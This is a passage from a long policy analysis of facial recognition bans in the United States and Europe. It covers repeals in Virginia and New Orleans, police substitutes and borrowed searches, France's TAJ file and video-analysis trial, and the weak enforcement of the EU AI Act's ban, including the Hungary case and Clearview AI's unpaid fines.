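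There was little evidence that the ban had made crimes harder to solve. Sergeant David Barnes told the council that police had a picture of a suspected serial rapist during the ban but identified him much later by his DNA, after he had attacked another woman. The Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) also cites cases from the Virginia debate. In one, an unsolved murder at a cash machine in Falls Church, police had pictures of the suspect but little else. In another, from before the ban, a search helped to clear a man whom an eyewitness had accused of a gang assault but who had been in jail elsewhere at the time.

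These cases are fair evidence that a ban has drawbacks. However, the trade body that collected them represents companies that sell the technology, and a search of the rapist's picture might have found no match. When Councilwoman Lesli Harris asked Barnes how often police had used face recognition before the ban and with what results, he had no figures. Legislators who voted for the change were making a reasonable guess that it would help.

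Requests from the police explain less of the change in the law in Virginia. Hardly any department used the technology once it was legal, which is odd if they had urgently needed it. Some may have wanted it for a rare case that never arose. Others may have had less reason to buy it because the state police could run searches for them even under the ban, as the bill's sponsor, Scott Surovell, pointed out.

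There is better evidence of lobbying. Clearview AI hired six lobbyists for the Virginia rewrite, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*, which cites the Virginia Mercury. The company had an interest in the rewrite because the exclusive control clause had closed the local police market to it. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* reports that Surovell said the industry had little say in the 2021 ban and that its lobbyists came prepared the next year.

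This shows that companies took part and probably influenced the terms, but not that they changed the result. Lawmakers who saw the ban as temporary might have replaced it anyway. In New Orleans, the mayor and the police led the campaign, with support from local business and civic groups. The accounts of the council's debates do not mention vendors' lobbyists.

Better accuracy helped justify the reversals more than it caused them. Police in New Orleans cited recent NIST results to answer accusations of racial bias, and Virginia wrote a NIST test into its law. But the leading facial recognition programs could already have passed a test requiring 98% accuracy when Virginia adopted its ban, so they did not first reach that level in the eight months before the reversal. The test made it easier for legislators who had voted for the ban because they feared errors to support its replacement.

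Adam Schwartz of EFF described the reversals as a "pendulum swing" between fear of surveillance and fear of crime. In New Orleans in 2025, fear of immigration enforcement made the council hesitate, which suggests that the pendulum can swing back for a new reason.

### How many bans survived

The table combines EFF's comparison of local bans with news reports, the trade association's surveys and Virginia's official code. It includes only the best-documented bans. "In force" means the ban was in effect in the year given and none of these sources reports a later repeal. Nobody has checked the table against every current city code, so a little-noticed amendment in a smaller city could be missing.

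| Place | Adopted | Status | Last confirmed | Main change or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 2019 | Amended | 2024 | Work phones allowed in 2019; looser oversight of new technology from 2024 |
| Oakland | 2019 | In force | 2022 | Residents can sue over any violation |
| Berkeley | 2019 | In force | 2022 | Also bars the use of others' results |
| Brookline, Massachusetts | 2019 | In force | 2022 | Staff who break the ban face discipline |
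| Alameda, California | 2019 | In force | 2021 | City may benefit from an FBI search |
| Boston | 2020 | In force | 2022 | Police may not ask others to search |
| Portland, Oregon | 2020 | In force | 2021 | Also restricts businesses |
| Portland, Maine | 2020 | In force | 2022 | Allows face locks on restricted buildings |
| Jackson, Mississippi | 2020 | In force | 2024 | First ban in a southern city |
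| Madison, Wisconsin | 2020 | In force | 2021 | Police may use results from businesses |
| Easthampton, Massachusetts | 2020 | In force | 2021 | Police may use results from other forces |
| Minneapolis | 2021 | In force | 2022 | Courts exclude evidence obtained in breach |
| King County, Washington | 2021 | In force | 2022 | Allows software that blurs faces |
| Baltimore | 2021 | Expired | End of 2022 | Covered businesses but not the city police |
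| New Orleans | 2020 | Partly repealed | 2022 | Searches on request for listed violent crimes |
| Syracuse, New York | 2026 | In force | March 2026 | New ban on biometric surveillance |
| Vermont | 2020 | Amended | 2021 | Exception for child sexual exploitation |
| Virginia | 2021 | Repealed in 2022 | July 2026 | Ban on campus police listed as effective again; local police probably too |
| California | 2019 | Expired | January 2023 | Covered body cameras only |

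The details for Alameda, Madison and Easthampton come from The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021), and Tonski's list of local measures (2026) includes the Syracuse ban.

Of the 16 local bans in the table, New Orleans's is the only one that a council voted to cut back substantially. Baltimore's expired. Wider counts also suggest that few bans were repealed. Cities and counties had adopted about 23 bans by the end of 2021, and in 2024 the Security Industry Association still counted 21, plus Vermont's, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. The two figures may rest on different definitions, and the second may include bans that had lapsed, so they are only roughly comparable. But the association wanted the bans repealed, so it would probably have noticed if many had been.

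The state bans did much worse than the city bans. Vermont, Virginia and California all weakened or lost theirs within about three years. Three cases are too few for a firm rule, but there is a likely explanation. Cities that ban face recognition tend to have many voters who distrust police surveillance, and those voters are still there when crime rises. A state legislature also has to satisfy places that never wanted a ban. Companies have more to gain from lobbying it, too, because one vote decides whether they can sell to every local police force in the state.

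New bans became rare after 2021, but states kept passing limits on police use of facial recognition. Laperruque counts 15 states with restrictions at the end of 2024, up from 12 in 2022. Montana in 2023 and Utah in 2024 became the first to require a warrant, with exceptions such as emergencies. Maryland limited searches to listed serious crimes and required prosecutors to tell defendants about the searches. These laws allow police uses that San Francisco bans, but they give people more protection in states that previously had no rules.

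## Lawful substitutes and borrowed searches

Most American city bans and the EU's ban on live identification remain in force, but police there still identify people by their faces. They may search a recording after the event, use a technique the ban does not cover, or get the identification from someone the ban does not bind.

Some of these practices are more objectionable than others. If a legislature deliberately left recordings out of its ban, the ban is working as intended. An officer who asks a neighbouring force to run a forbidden search is evading the rule, and may be breaking it. In other cases, the drafters seem not to have foreseen what happened.

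### Searching the recording instead of the crowd

The AI Act classes retrospective identification as high-risk instead of banning it, and sets conditions for police in Article 26(10).

As adopted in 2024, Article 26(10) requires police to get permission when they search recordings for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime. Permission can come from a court or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. Police must request it beforehand or within 48 hours, and they may search only as far as the investigation of a specific offence strictly requires. If the request is rejected, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. They may not use a match as the sole basis for a decision that harms someone's legal position.

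Article 26(10) also forbids untargeted searches, meaning those with no link to a crime, a criminal case, a real threat of a crime or a specific missing person. Police could not, for example, run a day's footage of a quiet square through the software to list everyone who was there.

The permission rule has a large exception. Police do not need permission to identify a potential suspect for the first time if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. A detective can use this exception to find the name of an unknown man pictured robbing a shop, which is probably one of the most common reasons to search. Police need permission later if they want to find the same man in other recordings.

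The rules for recordings have no list of offences and no minimum sentence, so police who may not scan a neighbourhood live for a burglar may search last night's footage for him. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) argues that retrospective searches are banned in practice until a country updates its own law. The Act's text gives this reading little support. Article 5 expressly requires a national authorising law for live identification, while Article 26(10) only allows countries to pass stricter laws.

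These safeguards were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for this class of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Article 26 is among the postponed rules.

The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that supervise and certify high-risk systems, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is a good reason to give software companies more time, since they need standards to prove that a product is accurate enough, but a weaker reason to delay the permission rule, because police do not need a technical standard to ask a judge for permission.

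The ban on live identification took effect in February 2025, 34 months before the Act's safeguards for the obvious substitute begin. The original timetable left a gap of 18 months. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt high-risk systems already in use, and the amended Act gives older components of the EU's own large databases until the end of 2030, according to *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Until the safeguards apply, police must still follow data protection law, which allows biometric searches only where strictly necessary.

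Legislators knowingly left recordings out of the ban, since Parliament had asked to include most searches of recordings and dropped the request in negotiations. A police force that waited for a crowd to go home only to escape the ban would defeat the ban's purpose, but that motive would be hard to prove because most investigations begin after the event.

### French searches of the criminal records file

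No law authorises French police to use live identification, but they search faces on a large scale. They use the TAJ (*traitement d'antécédents judiciaires*), a national file on people whom police have treated as suspects in past investigations. According to a written question in the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, face searches in the file rose from 375,000 in 2019 to one million in 2024, or about 2,700 a day.

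A member's question to a minister is weaker evidence than a count published by the ministry, so these figures are best treated as orders of magnitude. An earlier information report for the Assemblée nationale supports the general picture, warning that massive use of the file was weakening the legal safeguards. The total doesn't show how many searches began with a picture from a crime scene and how many with a person standing in front of an officer.

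The second kind is the controversial one. Officers may run face searches in the TAJ only in judicial investigations, under the control of the judicial authorities, and only with special authorisation, according to a question put to the interior minister in July 2026 (Assemblée nationale). They may not use these searches in street identity checks. An officer who misuses the file risks prison and a fine of €300,000, and the ministry reminded its staff of the rule in 2022, according to another question in the Assemblée nationale.

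The police inspectorate nevertheless reported in 2023 that officers very frequently used the file during identity checks in the street. It expected unjustified searches to increase as more officers received a work phone called NEO. In March 2026 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that they had increased. Its findings concerned an app that compares a photograph taken on the phone with those in the file, and Bénard asked the minister about them in *Utilisation illégale de la reconnaissance faciale et fichage de la population*. Several officers said they had received no recent order to stop.

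Members of the gendarmerie, the military force that polices much of rural France, dispute this account and insist that the file is closely monitored. Biometric Update's *French police use of real time facial recognition comes under scrutiny*, which reports their response, dates the matching tool on NEO phones to 2025, after a desktop version in 2022. If those dates are right, the phones cannot explain the rise to a million searches in 2024, and the inspectorate's 2023 warning must have been about consulting the file in general, perhaps by name. The phones may have increased the total since then.

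The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net objects to all face searches in the TAJ, including those in ordinary investigations. It argues that no statute regulates them and that their only basis is a short mention in a 2012 decree, which lets the file hold photographs suitable for face recognition. The group lost a lawsuit over the file, so its view is not the law, but a million searches a year should normally have a firmer legal basis than a short mention in a decree.

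The AI Act's negotiators chose to keep uses like searching the TAJ with a picture from a crime scene lawful. The Act probably does not forbid open street checks either, because its preamble lets officers identify a person in front of them who refuses to give a name. But if the accounts of the officers and the inspectorate are accurate, these checks break French rules that are older and stricter than the Act.

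### Software that looks for events

For the 2024 Olympics, France allowed software to analyse live video without identifying anyone. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 limits the software to detecting events that the authorities have defined in advance, such as an abandoned bag or a sudden crowd movement. It may be used only to prevent terrorism or serious threats to people's safety.

As written, the 2023 law sets strict limits. The software may not process biometric data, use face recognition or link its results automatically to other files of personal data. It may only alert an operator to an event, and the alert cannot by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about a person. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale repeats these terms.

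The time limit proved much less durable. Parliament has now set the end of the trial at three different dates.

| Measure | End of the trial | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Olympics law, May 2023 | 31 March 2025 | Took effect |
| Government amendment to a transport security bill, 2025 | 31 December 2027 | Constitutional Council struck it down |
| Law on the 2030 Winter Olympics, March 2026 | 31 December 2027 | Took effect |
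| Ripost law, 2026 | 31 December 2030 | Took effect |

The first attempt to extend the trial was the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 237 (Rect)*. The Constitutional Council rejected it on procedural grounds in April 2025 because it did not have even an indirect link to the bill to which the government had attached it (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). The trial had already run out by then, and parliament revived it almost a year later.

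The latest extension is in the Ripost law, a broad public-order act that also covers illegal raves and dangerous driving. The text parliament passed in July 2026, published by the Sénat, the upper house, moves the end date to 31 December 2030. In August the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) confirms that the extension survived as Article 50 of the published act.

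Until now, the trial covered sports, leisure and cultural events and the transport around them. The law also extends it to other large gatherings, such as an international summit, and to public buildings or places at particular risk, which the interior minister will list. Parliament's text allowed the analysis for one month at a time at events and for up to three months at places facing exceptional circumstances, both renewable. At places at permanent risk, the analysis could run for as long as the cameras' permit. La Quadrature du Net mentions only the three-month limit in its account of the published act, but expects renewals to make the surveillance almost permanent. It adds that officials have already judged the risk sufficient at Taylor Swift concerts and Paris Saint-Germain matches.

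The government's case rests on the trial's poor results. A Sénat evaluation found the Olympic results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping or dropping the technology. Two senators therefore recommended testing it in more places, and the government cites their advice in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026). More data would help. The lawmaker who steered the previous extension through the Assemblée nationale also argued that there had been too little time before the Games for a proper test, though he added that an experiment is not meant to go on forever.

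This reasoning makes it very hard for the trial to fail, because good results would support a permanent law and unclear results have twice supported an extension. The trial also continued after the official evaluation committee doubted that the software was effective or useful. Left-wing members of the Assemblée nationale concluded that the government was preparing to make the trial permanent, and the new end date strengthens their argument.

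The software is a weak substitute for live identification, however, because it can detect that somebody has left a bag but not who it was. The Ripost law also did not change the paragraph that forbids face recognition. The trial has therefore continued past its original end date without yet weakening the limit on identification. Parliament refused at least one further step, when a joint committee of both houses dropped a proposal to legalise software that analyses shoppers' movements.

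Police can identify a person after the alert. A report for the Assemblée nationale explains that if the alert leads to a criminal investigation, police may keep the recording and analyse it with software at the request of the judicial authorities. They may also compare a suspect's picture with the TAJ police database. Each step has its own legal basis, and none of them identifies people live.

### Following the car instead of the face

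Number plate readers are a closer substitute, because a plate usually identifies the car's owner. The same Ripost law considerably expands their use. In parliament's text, police, gendarmerie and customs cameras photograph vehicles and their occupants, and the authorities keep the data for a year. Authorised officers may consult it for the first month. After that, they may consult it only with a magistrate's permission and only for a judicial investigation or a search for a missing person. Police may also get data from readers that other public bodies and private companies operate.

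The text expressly forbids face recognition on these pictures. But police can use plate readers to look for suspects in fraud and ordinary car theft, which the AI Act does not accept as reasons for a live face search. Police can also use the readers for a limited time to keep order at large gatherings. A protester who drives to a demonstration may therefore leave a record on the way, even though cameras are not allowed to identify her face once she arrives.

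The AI Act's ban covers only biometric features, so it does not apply to number-plate readers. These identify passing cars but not their drivers, and they reveal nothing about people on foot. Police used them long before the Act, so it would be wrong to call them an evasion of the ban.

### Searches by neighbouring forces

American city bans on facial recognition usually cover recordings as well as live video, so police there cannot avoid a ban by searching the footage later. Some officers have instead asked a police force without a ban to run the search for them. In May 2024, The Washington Post reported, based on police documents, that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had done this repeatedly.

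San Francisco police had asked for at least five facial recognition searches since the city's 2019 ban. Some went to the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which serves forces across the region, and others to police in neighbouring Daly City. None produced a match. Austin officers received the results of at least 13 searches after their city's 2020 ban and appeared to get hits on some of them, according to the Post's report, as quoted in Slashdot's *Police Found Ways to Use Facial Recognition Tech*.

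These numbers are tiny for two large cities over four or five years, and they suggest that the bans stopped most searches. They are also minimum figures, because only requests that leave a written record can be counted. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, said police were using the technology without saying so. *Police circumvent FRT bans by asking neighbors for help* (Kennedy, 2024) reports his description of how officers can get a search without asking for one. They send other departments a "be on the lookout" flyer with a suspect's photograph. If a colleague elsewhere runs the picture through software and sends back a name, the first officer can deny having requested a search.

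Something similar can happen even when nobody intends to evade a ban. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the FBI published photographs of rioters and asked for help. The Markup reported that Miami police assigned two detectives to run the faces through Clearview's app. Any police force that publishes a picture may receive a name found through face recognition, even if it didn't want the technology used.

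Whether a borrowed search breaks the law depends on the wording of the ban. San Francisco's ordinance forbids city departments both the technology itself and obtaining or using information from it, so a department that asks Daly City to run a face recognition search violates the ordinance. In Madison, by contrast, the council wrote an exception into its ban that lets police use results from businesses.

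A ban on using other people's results can keep police from following good leads. If Daly City police identify a murderer while working on their own case, few people would want San Francisco detectives to ignore the name. A council could let police accept a match they did not request but forbid them to ask for one. The flyers show how easily an officer could abuse such a rule.

### Project NOLA and the alerts in New Orleans

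New Orleans police received live alerts from Project NOLA, a private nonprofit run by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde. It operates more than 5,000 cameras in the city, and over 200 of them had face recognition when The Washington Post investigated in May 2025. The software compared passers-by with a watchlist and sent possible matches to officers' phones through an app. Police had used the network for at least two years, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025), which summarises the investigation.

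Project NOLA had no formal contract with the city, as Newser's *New Orleans is peppered with facial recognition cameras* notes, so the council had no agreement to examine or vote on. The organisation also decides who goes on its "hot list", which SecurityInfoWatch's *Who Controls Live Facial Recognition?* describes as roughly 250 people, including people wanted by police and others whom Project NOLA considers to be involved in violent crime. Gadget Review's *New Orleans' Secret AI Surveillance Makes Minority Report Real* reports a much larger database of 30,000 people and credits the network with 34 arrests. Those arrests are poor evidence of how well the network works, because neither the number of false alerts nor the number of arrests that police would have made anyway is known.

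Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025. She said one of her captains had raised the problem and some officers had downloaded the app. "We weren't sure it fully squared with the city's ordinance," she said in an interview reported by local radio station ALT 92.3. She also said the technology had undeniable benefits. The pause came about two months after the Post began asking for records of the alerts, so the reporters' questions probably contributed to her decision.

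The city's independent police monitor was reportedly concerned too. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA's facial recognition push raises legal and civil rights questions* cites people familiar with the matter, who said the ordinance allowed face recognition only after an incident and with a supervisor's approval. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) calls the police's use of the system a clear violation. That seems right for the app, because the ordinance as amended in 2022 lets an officer request a search for a particular violent crime, and an automatic alert about a passer-by involves neither a request nor a supervisor.

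The arrangement after the pause is harder to classify. Project NOLA's cameras kept scanning, but its own staff now receive the alerts and may then notify the police. A private network that checks every face in a busy street and then calls the police does nearly the same job as the app, though the council surely did not mean to forbid officers to respond when a resident recognises a wanted man and calls them. The drafters wrote rules for officers who ask for a search, and seem not to have expected someone to offer the results unasked.

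A December report on Michigan Public (2025) attributed the network to private initiative and political inaction. "Inaction" is a little harsh, since the council had debated a proposal to authorise live identification that year before its sponsor withdrew it. But the council did not close the gap, so the cameras continued to operate under an ordinance written for something else.

European law might not settle such a case easily either. An organisation that chose its own cameras and watchlist could argue that it was not acting on behalf of the police and so fell outside the AI Act's ban. It would still have to comply with data protection law, which has no equivalent in New Orleans. Officers who received live alerts on their phones could hardly deny using the system.

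### Federal agencies in cities with bans

City bans do not apply to federal agencies. San Francisco's ban did not affect federal use at airports and ports, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported when the city's supervisors adopted it. Only Congress could bind the federal agencies, so the city could not have changed this with better drafting.

A city can forbid its police to ask the FBI for a match or to use one, as Boston's ban on requesting searches does, or it can accept such help, as Alameda chose to. It cannot control what federal officers do with pictures they already hold. Residents who supported a ban because they feared immigration enforcement may therefore get less from it than those who feared the city police.

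### What remains after a ban on live matching

Live identification needs cameras, a database of known faces and software to compare the footage with the database. The AI Act bans the comparison in certain circumstances but leaves almost everything else in place. Its separate ban on scraping faces from the internet does not affect a file such as the TAJ, which police built from their own photographs.

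In video analysis software such as the Israeli program BriefCam, face recognition is one function among several, and an administrator can turn it on or off without touching a camera. Disclose revealed in November 2023 that French police had used BriefCam since 2015. Three inspectorates then investigated for the interior ministry in Duthe, Girault and colleagues (2024), *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police*. According to a later question in the Assemblée nationale, the national police stopped using the software, its face recognition function was off, and the inspectors confirmed that police had used it outside the legal framework until 2023.

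Legislators have good reasons for not banning the other parts. Cameras record thefts and traffic accidents, police need photographs of convicted offenders, and video software can find a red car in hours of footage without examining a face. Even San Francisco's ban, which also prohibits possessing the technology, lets police use footage from private cameras, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*.

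The remaining equipment makes a ban easier to reverse. If France passed a law authorising live identification, its police would already have cameras in the streets, photographs in the TAJ and experience with matching software. They would still need to connect these parts and meet the Act's conditions.

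## Who detects and punishes a breach

A ban on use leaves the cameras, databases and software in place, so it works only if somebody finds out when police connect them unlawfully. Suppose police in an EU country that has no law authorising live face matching use it at a railway station for one weekend. They can be penalised only if somebody notices, has the right to complain and can obtain the system's logs. The complaint must then reach a body that does not answer to the police and can impose a penalty serious enough to deter them.

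### Supervisors in the European Union

The ban on live identification took effect in February 2025, but the AI Act's rules on supervision did not apply until 2 August 2026. National courts could apply the ban in the 18 months between, so a passer-by scanned at a station could in theory have sued. The rules on fines applied from August 2025, but many countries had not yet named an authority to impose them.

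Three sets of authorities enforce the bans, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission's AI Office handles systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises EU institutions, including the police agency Europol. National authorities handle everything else, including national and local police.

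The Act requires high-risk biometric systems used by police to have a supervisor as independent as a data protection authority. A country may choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions. Without this rule, a government could let one office of the interior ministry supervise another.

In Italy, a draft decree of June 2026 would give most market surveillance to the national cybersecurity agency and leave the data protection authority its existing remit, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. The cybersecurity agency answers to the prime minister, so Italy can meet the Act's requirement only if the data protection authority supervises the police.

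Denmark moved faster than most countries. Its AI law so far covers only the enforcement of the bans, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The government's digital agency supervises five of them, including the ban on scraping faces from the internet, and the data protection agency supervises two more, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. The eighth ban, on live identification, does not bind Danish police. When the Act's newer rules, such as those on chatbots and manipulated images, took effect in August 2026, Denmark had no supervisor or complaint route for them (B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026)).

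### How anyone would notice

Travellers at the station cannot see whether the cameras are matching faces, and they have no access to the EU's register of police systems. Police must notify the regulators of each live use, but officers who did not get a judge's approval are unlikely to do so. The yearly figures will therefore show how countries apply the exceptions but will include very little about breaches.

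An inspector who knew which system to inspect could learn what happened from its logs. But the Act's detailed rules on keeping logs are among the requirements for high-risk systems that legislators postponed to December 2027.

Article 85 gives anyone the right to complain to the market surveillance authority, as EDRi points out in its guide for campaigners. Complainants do not have to prove that the camera scanned them, which helps when nobody knows whom it scanned. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account, and the article gives the complainant no right to a decision. Data protection law is stronger here because it also lets people challenge the regulator in court.

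An Austrian case shows the process working under that older law. Police compared a protest photograph with a database of more than 600,000 faces and opened a criminal investigation against an innocent person. The data protection authority ruled that the police had acted unlawfully, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, an account by epicenter.works, the digital rights group that brought the complaint. Being investigated gives a person a reason to ask questions, so there would probably have been no complaint if the software had found nobody.

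### Fines on public bodies

The maximum fine for breaking one of the Act's bans is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines*, the percentage applies only to undertakings (businesses). A police force has no turnover, so it would face at most the fixed sum.

A public body that breaks a ban may face no fine, because each EU member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. Data protection law leaves countries the same choice, and they have chosen differently. In 2021 Sweden's privacy regulator fined the police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview AI's face search app. The Austrian authority that ruled for the innocent protester cannot fine public authorities. For the EU's own institutions, the AI Act sets a maximum fine of €1.5 million for breaking a ban.

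There is a reasonable case for exempting the police from fines, because taxpayers fund the payment, the money goes back to the state, and a minister who approves of the cameras can top up the budget. But a fine also forces a police chief to explain the expense, and the Swedish regulator evidently thought that was worth doing.

Detectives may worry more about losing evidence than about a fine. Italy's police rules forbid them to use the results of an unlawful live search, so they could lose the case by running one. The rule works only if the court learns about the search. Harsh personal penalties also achieve little when they are rarely imposed. French officers risk prison for misusing the criminal records file, yet the police inspectorate found that they often searched it during street checks.

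### Cases under Article 5 by late 2026

No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5 by late 2026. The closest thing to a formal case is a set of inspections that Denmark's digital agency completed in September (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). The inspections covered telemarketing, among other things. Live identification is outside the agency's remit.

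Four months of full enforcement is too short a time to call the absence of fines a failure. Investigations are slow, and police in most countries may have obeyed the ban. But there would also be no fines if supervisors never looked for breaches, so the lack of fines is poor evidence either way.

### The Commission and Hungary

A national supervisor can stop a search that breaches EU law but cannot repeal the national law that allows it. To challenge such a law, the EU relies mainly on the Commission, which can bring infringement proceedings against the member state. Complainants cannot force it to do so. The Commission first sends a formal letter, then a reasoned opinion, and finally takes the state to the Court of Justice. The Court can suspend the national law during the case and can later impose financial penalties on a state that ignores its judgment.

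Hungary's 2025 law, which extended face searches to people at banned marches, was an early test of whether the Commission would act. Seventeen governments urged it to use its full powers if Hungary did not change course, as Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ+ surveillance* reports. The Commission said it would examine the law, and a spokesperson added that its legality depended on whether police used live or retrospective software.

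People who had negotiated the AI Act were more certain. Brando Benifei said Hungary's law appeared to allow live surveillance that clearly fell under the ban. Laura Caroli, who had negotiated for him, said the Act no longer permitted such operations, according to heise online's *Pride parades*.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and its partners tried to use the system's design to settle whether police identify people during protests. ECNL's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025) notes that police now have a direct connection to the forensic institute's software. This is good evidence that police can identify people during a protest, but it does not prove that an officer did so on a particular day.

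In September 2025, before a Pride march in Pécs, the groups again asked the Commission for infringement proceedings (ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025)). They also wanted a faster procedure and a court order suspending the laws until judgment (EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary*). EFF called the Commission's failure to respond to campaigners a real cause of concern. No infringement case over the face searches appears to have followed by late 2026.

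The Commission has to prove a breach, which was difficult because it cannot inspect Hungarian police computers. But it could have challenged the law itself, which allowed immediate searches for petty offences without a judge's permission. A court can assess a law's text without knowing how officers used it. Hungary would have had to argue in court that its police searched only afterwards.

Legal action by the Commission was also slow. The police bans rely on Hungary's 2021 law on showing homosexuality to minors. The Commission had begun a separate case over that law, and that case was still running four years after the law passed (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). Without an order suspending the face searches, a new case at that speed would have outlasted several marches. The Commission warned Italy more quickly in July 2026, but the warning was a spokesperson's remark and had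 no legal force.

### Remedies in American cities

American ordinances rely less on regulators and more on residents, courts and councils. The remedies vary a great deal from place to place.

| Place | What the law provides | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Anyone may ask a court to stop a violation | The city first gets 30 days to correct it |
| Oakland | Anyone may ask for a court order; people subjected to a violation can claim at least $1,000 | They have to find out about it |
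| Minneapolis | Courts exclude evidence obtained in breach | The judge has to know about the search |
| Brookline, Massachusetts | Staff who break the ban face discipline | The town has to investigate its own employees |
| New Orleans | Police report their requests to the council every quarter | Police write the reports |
| Virginia, under the 2022 law | Police publish their searches; misuse by an operator is a crime | Some departments left searches out |

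San Francisco and Oakland remove a common obstacle to lawsuits by treating any violation as an injury, so residents can sue without showing personal harm. San Francisco's 30-day period for correcting a violation works when a department has bought the wrong software and can return it. It is less useful against a single search, which is over before anyone complains.

Excluding evidence obtained through a breach gives defence lawyers a reason to look for one. But state law largely decides what evidence a criminal court admits, so a city council's power to bind the judge is doubtful. California's constitution generally requires courts to admit relevant evidence in criminal cases, so cities there have little room to copy Minneapolis.

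The best-known suit under San Francisco's ordinance concerned police access to cameras, not face recognition. Three activists, represented by EFF and the ACLU, sued in 2020 because police had watched the protests after George Floyd's killing through a business district's cameras. The ordinance required the Board of Supervisors to approve such access. In 2022 the trial judge ruled for the city because an exception covered existing practices and police had used the same network before the ordinance.

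No American court appears to have found a city in breach of a face recognition ban. A newspaper's records requests revealed that police in San Francisco and Austin had other agencies run face recognition searches for them, in some cases years earlier.

Lawsuits over wrongful arrests have achieved more, and they do not depend on a ban. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 in a 2024 settlement after a false face recognition match led police to arrest him. The city also agreed to bar arrests based on a match alone and to audit the cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. Williams could sue because he had spent a night in custody and learned why. People whose faces are searched in violation of a ban typically suffer no injury that serious and do not know about the search.

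San Francisco's controller also audits surveillance technology every year, comparing its use with the policies that supervisors have approved. The audits are a good way to catch a department that keeps licence plate data for too long. They are unlikely to catch a detective who emails a picture to a neighbouring force, because this involves no city equipment that an auditor would think to check.

In New Orleans, police reported their face searches to the city council. Politico reviewed the figures for October 2022 to August 2023 and found 19 requests, of which 15 went ahead. Nine searches produced no match, three of the six matches were wrong, and police made one arrest. Nearly all the searches concerned Black suspects. Council members had no such figures when they voted for the change in July 2022, so the reports were their first real evidence of how little the searches produced.

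The Washington Post found in 2025 that none of the arrests it examined from Project NOLA's live alerts had appeared in the same mandatory reports. A council member who relied on these reports would have concluded that police used face recognition a couple of times a month, and would not have learned of the larger practice, in which a private network scanned the streets for police.

### Why defendants may never find out

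Defendants have the strongest motive to expose an unlawful facial recognition search, but police often do not tell them about it. Forces usually treat a match as a lead, not as evidence. A detective who gets a name from the software shows the victim a line-up that includes that person's photograph. If the victim picks that photograph, the detective reports that a witness identified the suspect, and the prosecutor builds the case on that identification.

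In 2024, The Washington Post reviewed records of more than 1,000 investigations and found that police routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. In some reports, officers wrote only that they had identified the suspect through "investigative means".

Not disclosing a search hides mistakes as well as breaches. The software picks out people who look like the offender, so a witness may easily choose the wrong one, and a lawyer who does not know about the search cannot explain that risk to a jury.

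American prosecutors must hand over evidence that is favourable to the accused and important to the case. Many think this duty does not cover a lead they will not present in court. Police also argue that describing their methods helps criminals to avoid them. That may justify keeping some technical details secret, but a defendant can learn that a search took place without learning how to defeat it. Most criminal cases end in a guilty plea, so a defendant may accept a sentence before anyone has to decide what the prosecution should disclose.

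In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give Francisco Arteaga, a man accused of robbery, information about the face recognition program that had picked him out, including its error rates. Arteaga already knew that police had used the program. Maryland's law goes further by requiring prosecutors to tell defendants that police used face recognition. This requirement makes the law's limits on searches easier to enforce than a stricter ban without it.

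### Clearview AI and the fines it has not paid

Clearview AI, a New York company, collects photographs from social media, news sites and other public pages and sells searches of them to police and government agencies. Its database held more than 60 billion images in May 2025, according to Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*. European data protection law prohibits processing biometric data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and she finds that Clearview meets none.

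Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Vlačihová puts the European total, including Britain, at €107 million. There is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of these fines.

The company has no office in the EU and has not appointed the representative the law requires of foreign firms. The Greek authority failed to deliver its decision to the company. American courts generally do not collect penalties for foreign governments, so a regulator in Athens or Rome can do little against a company that keeps its money in the United States.

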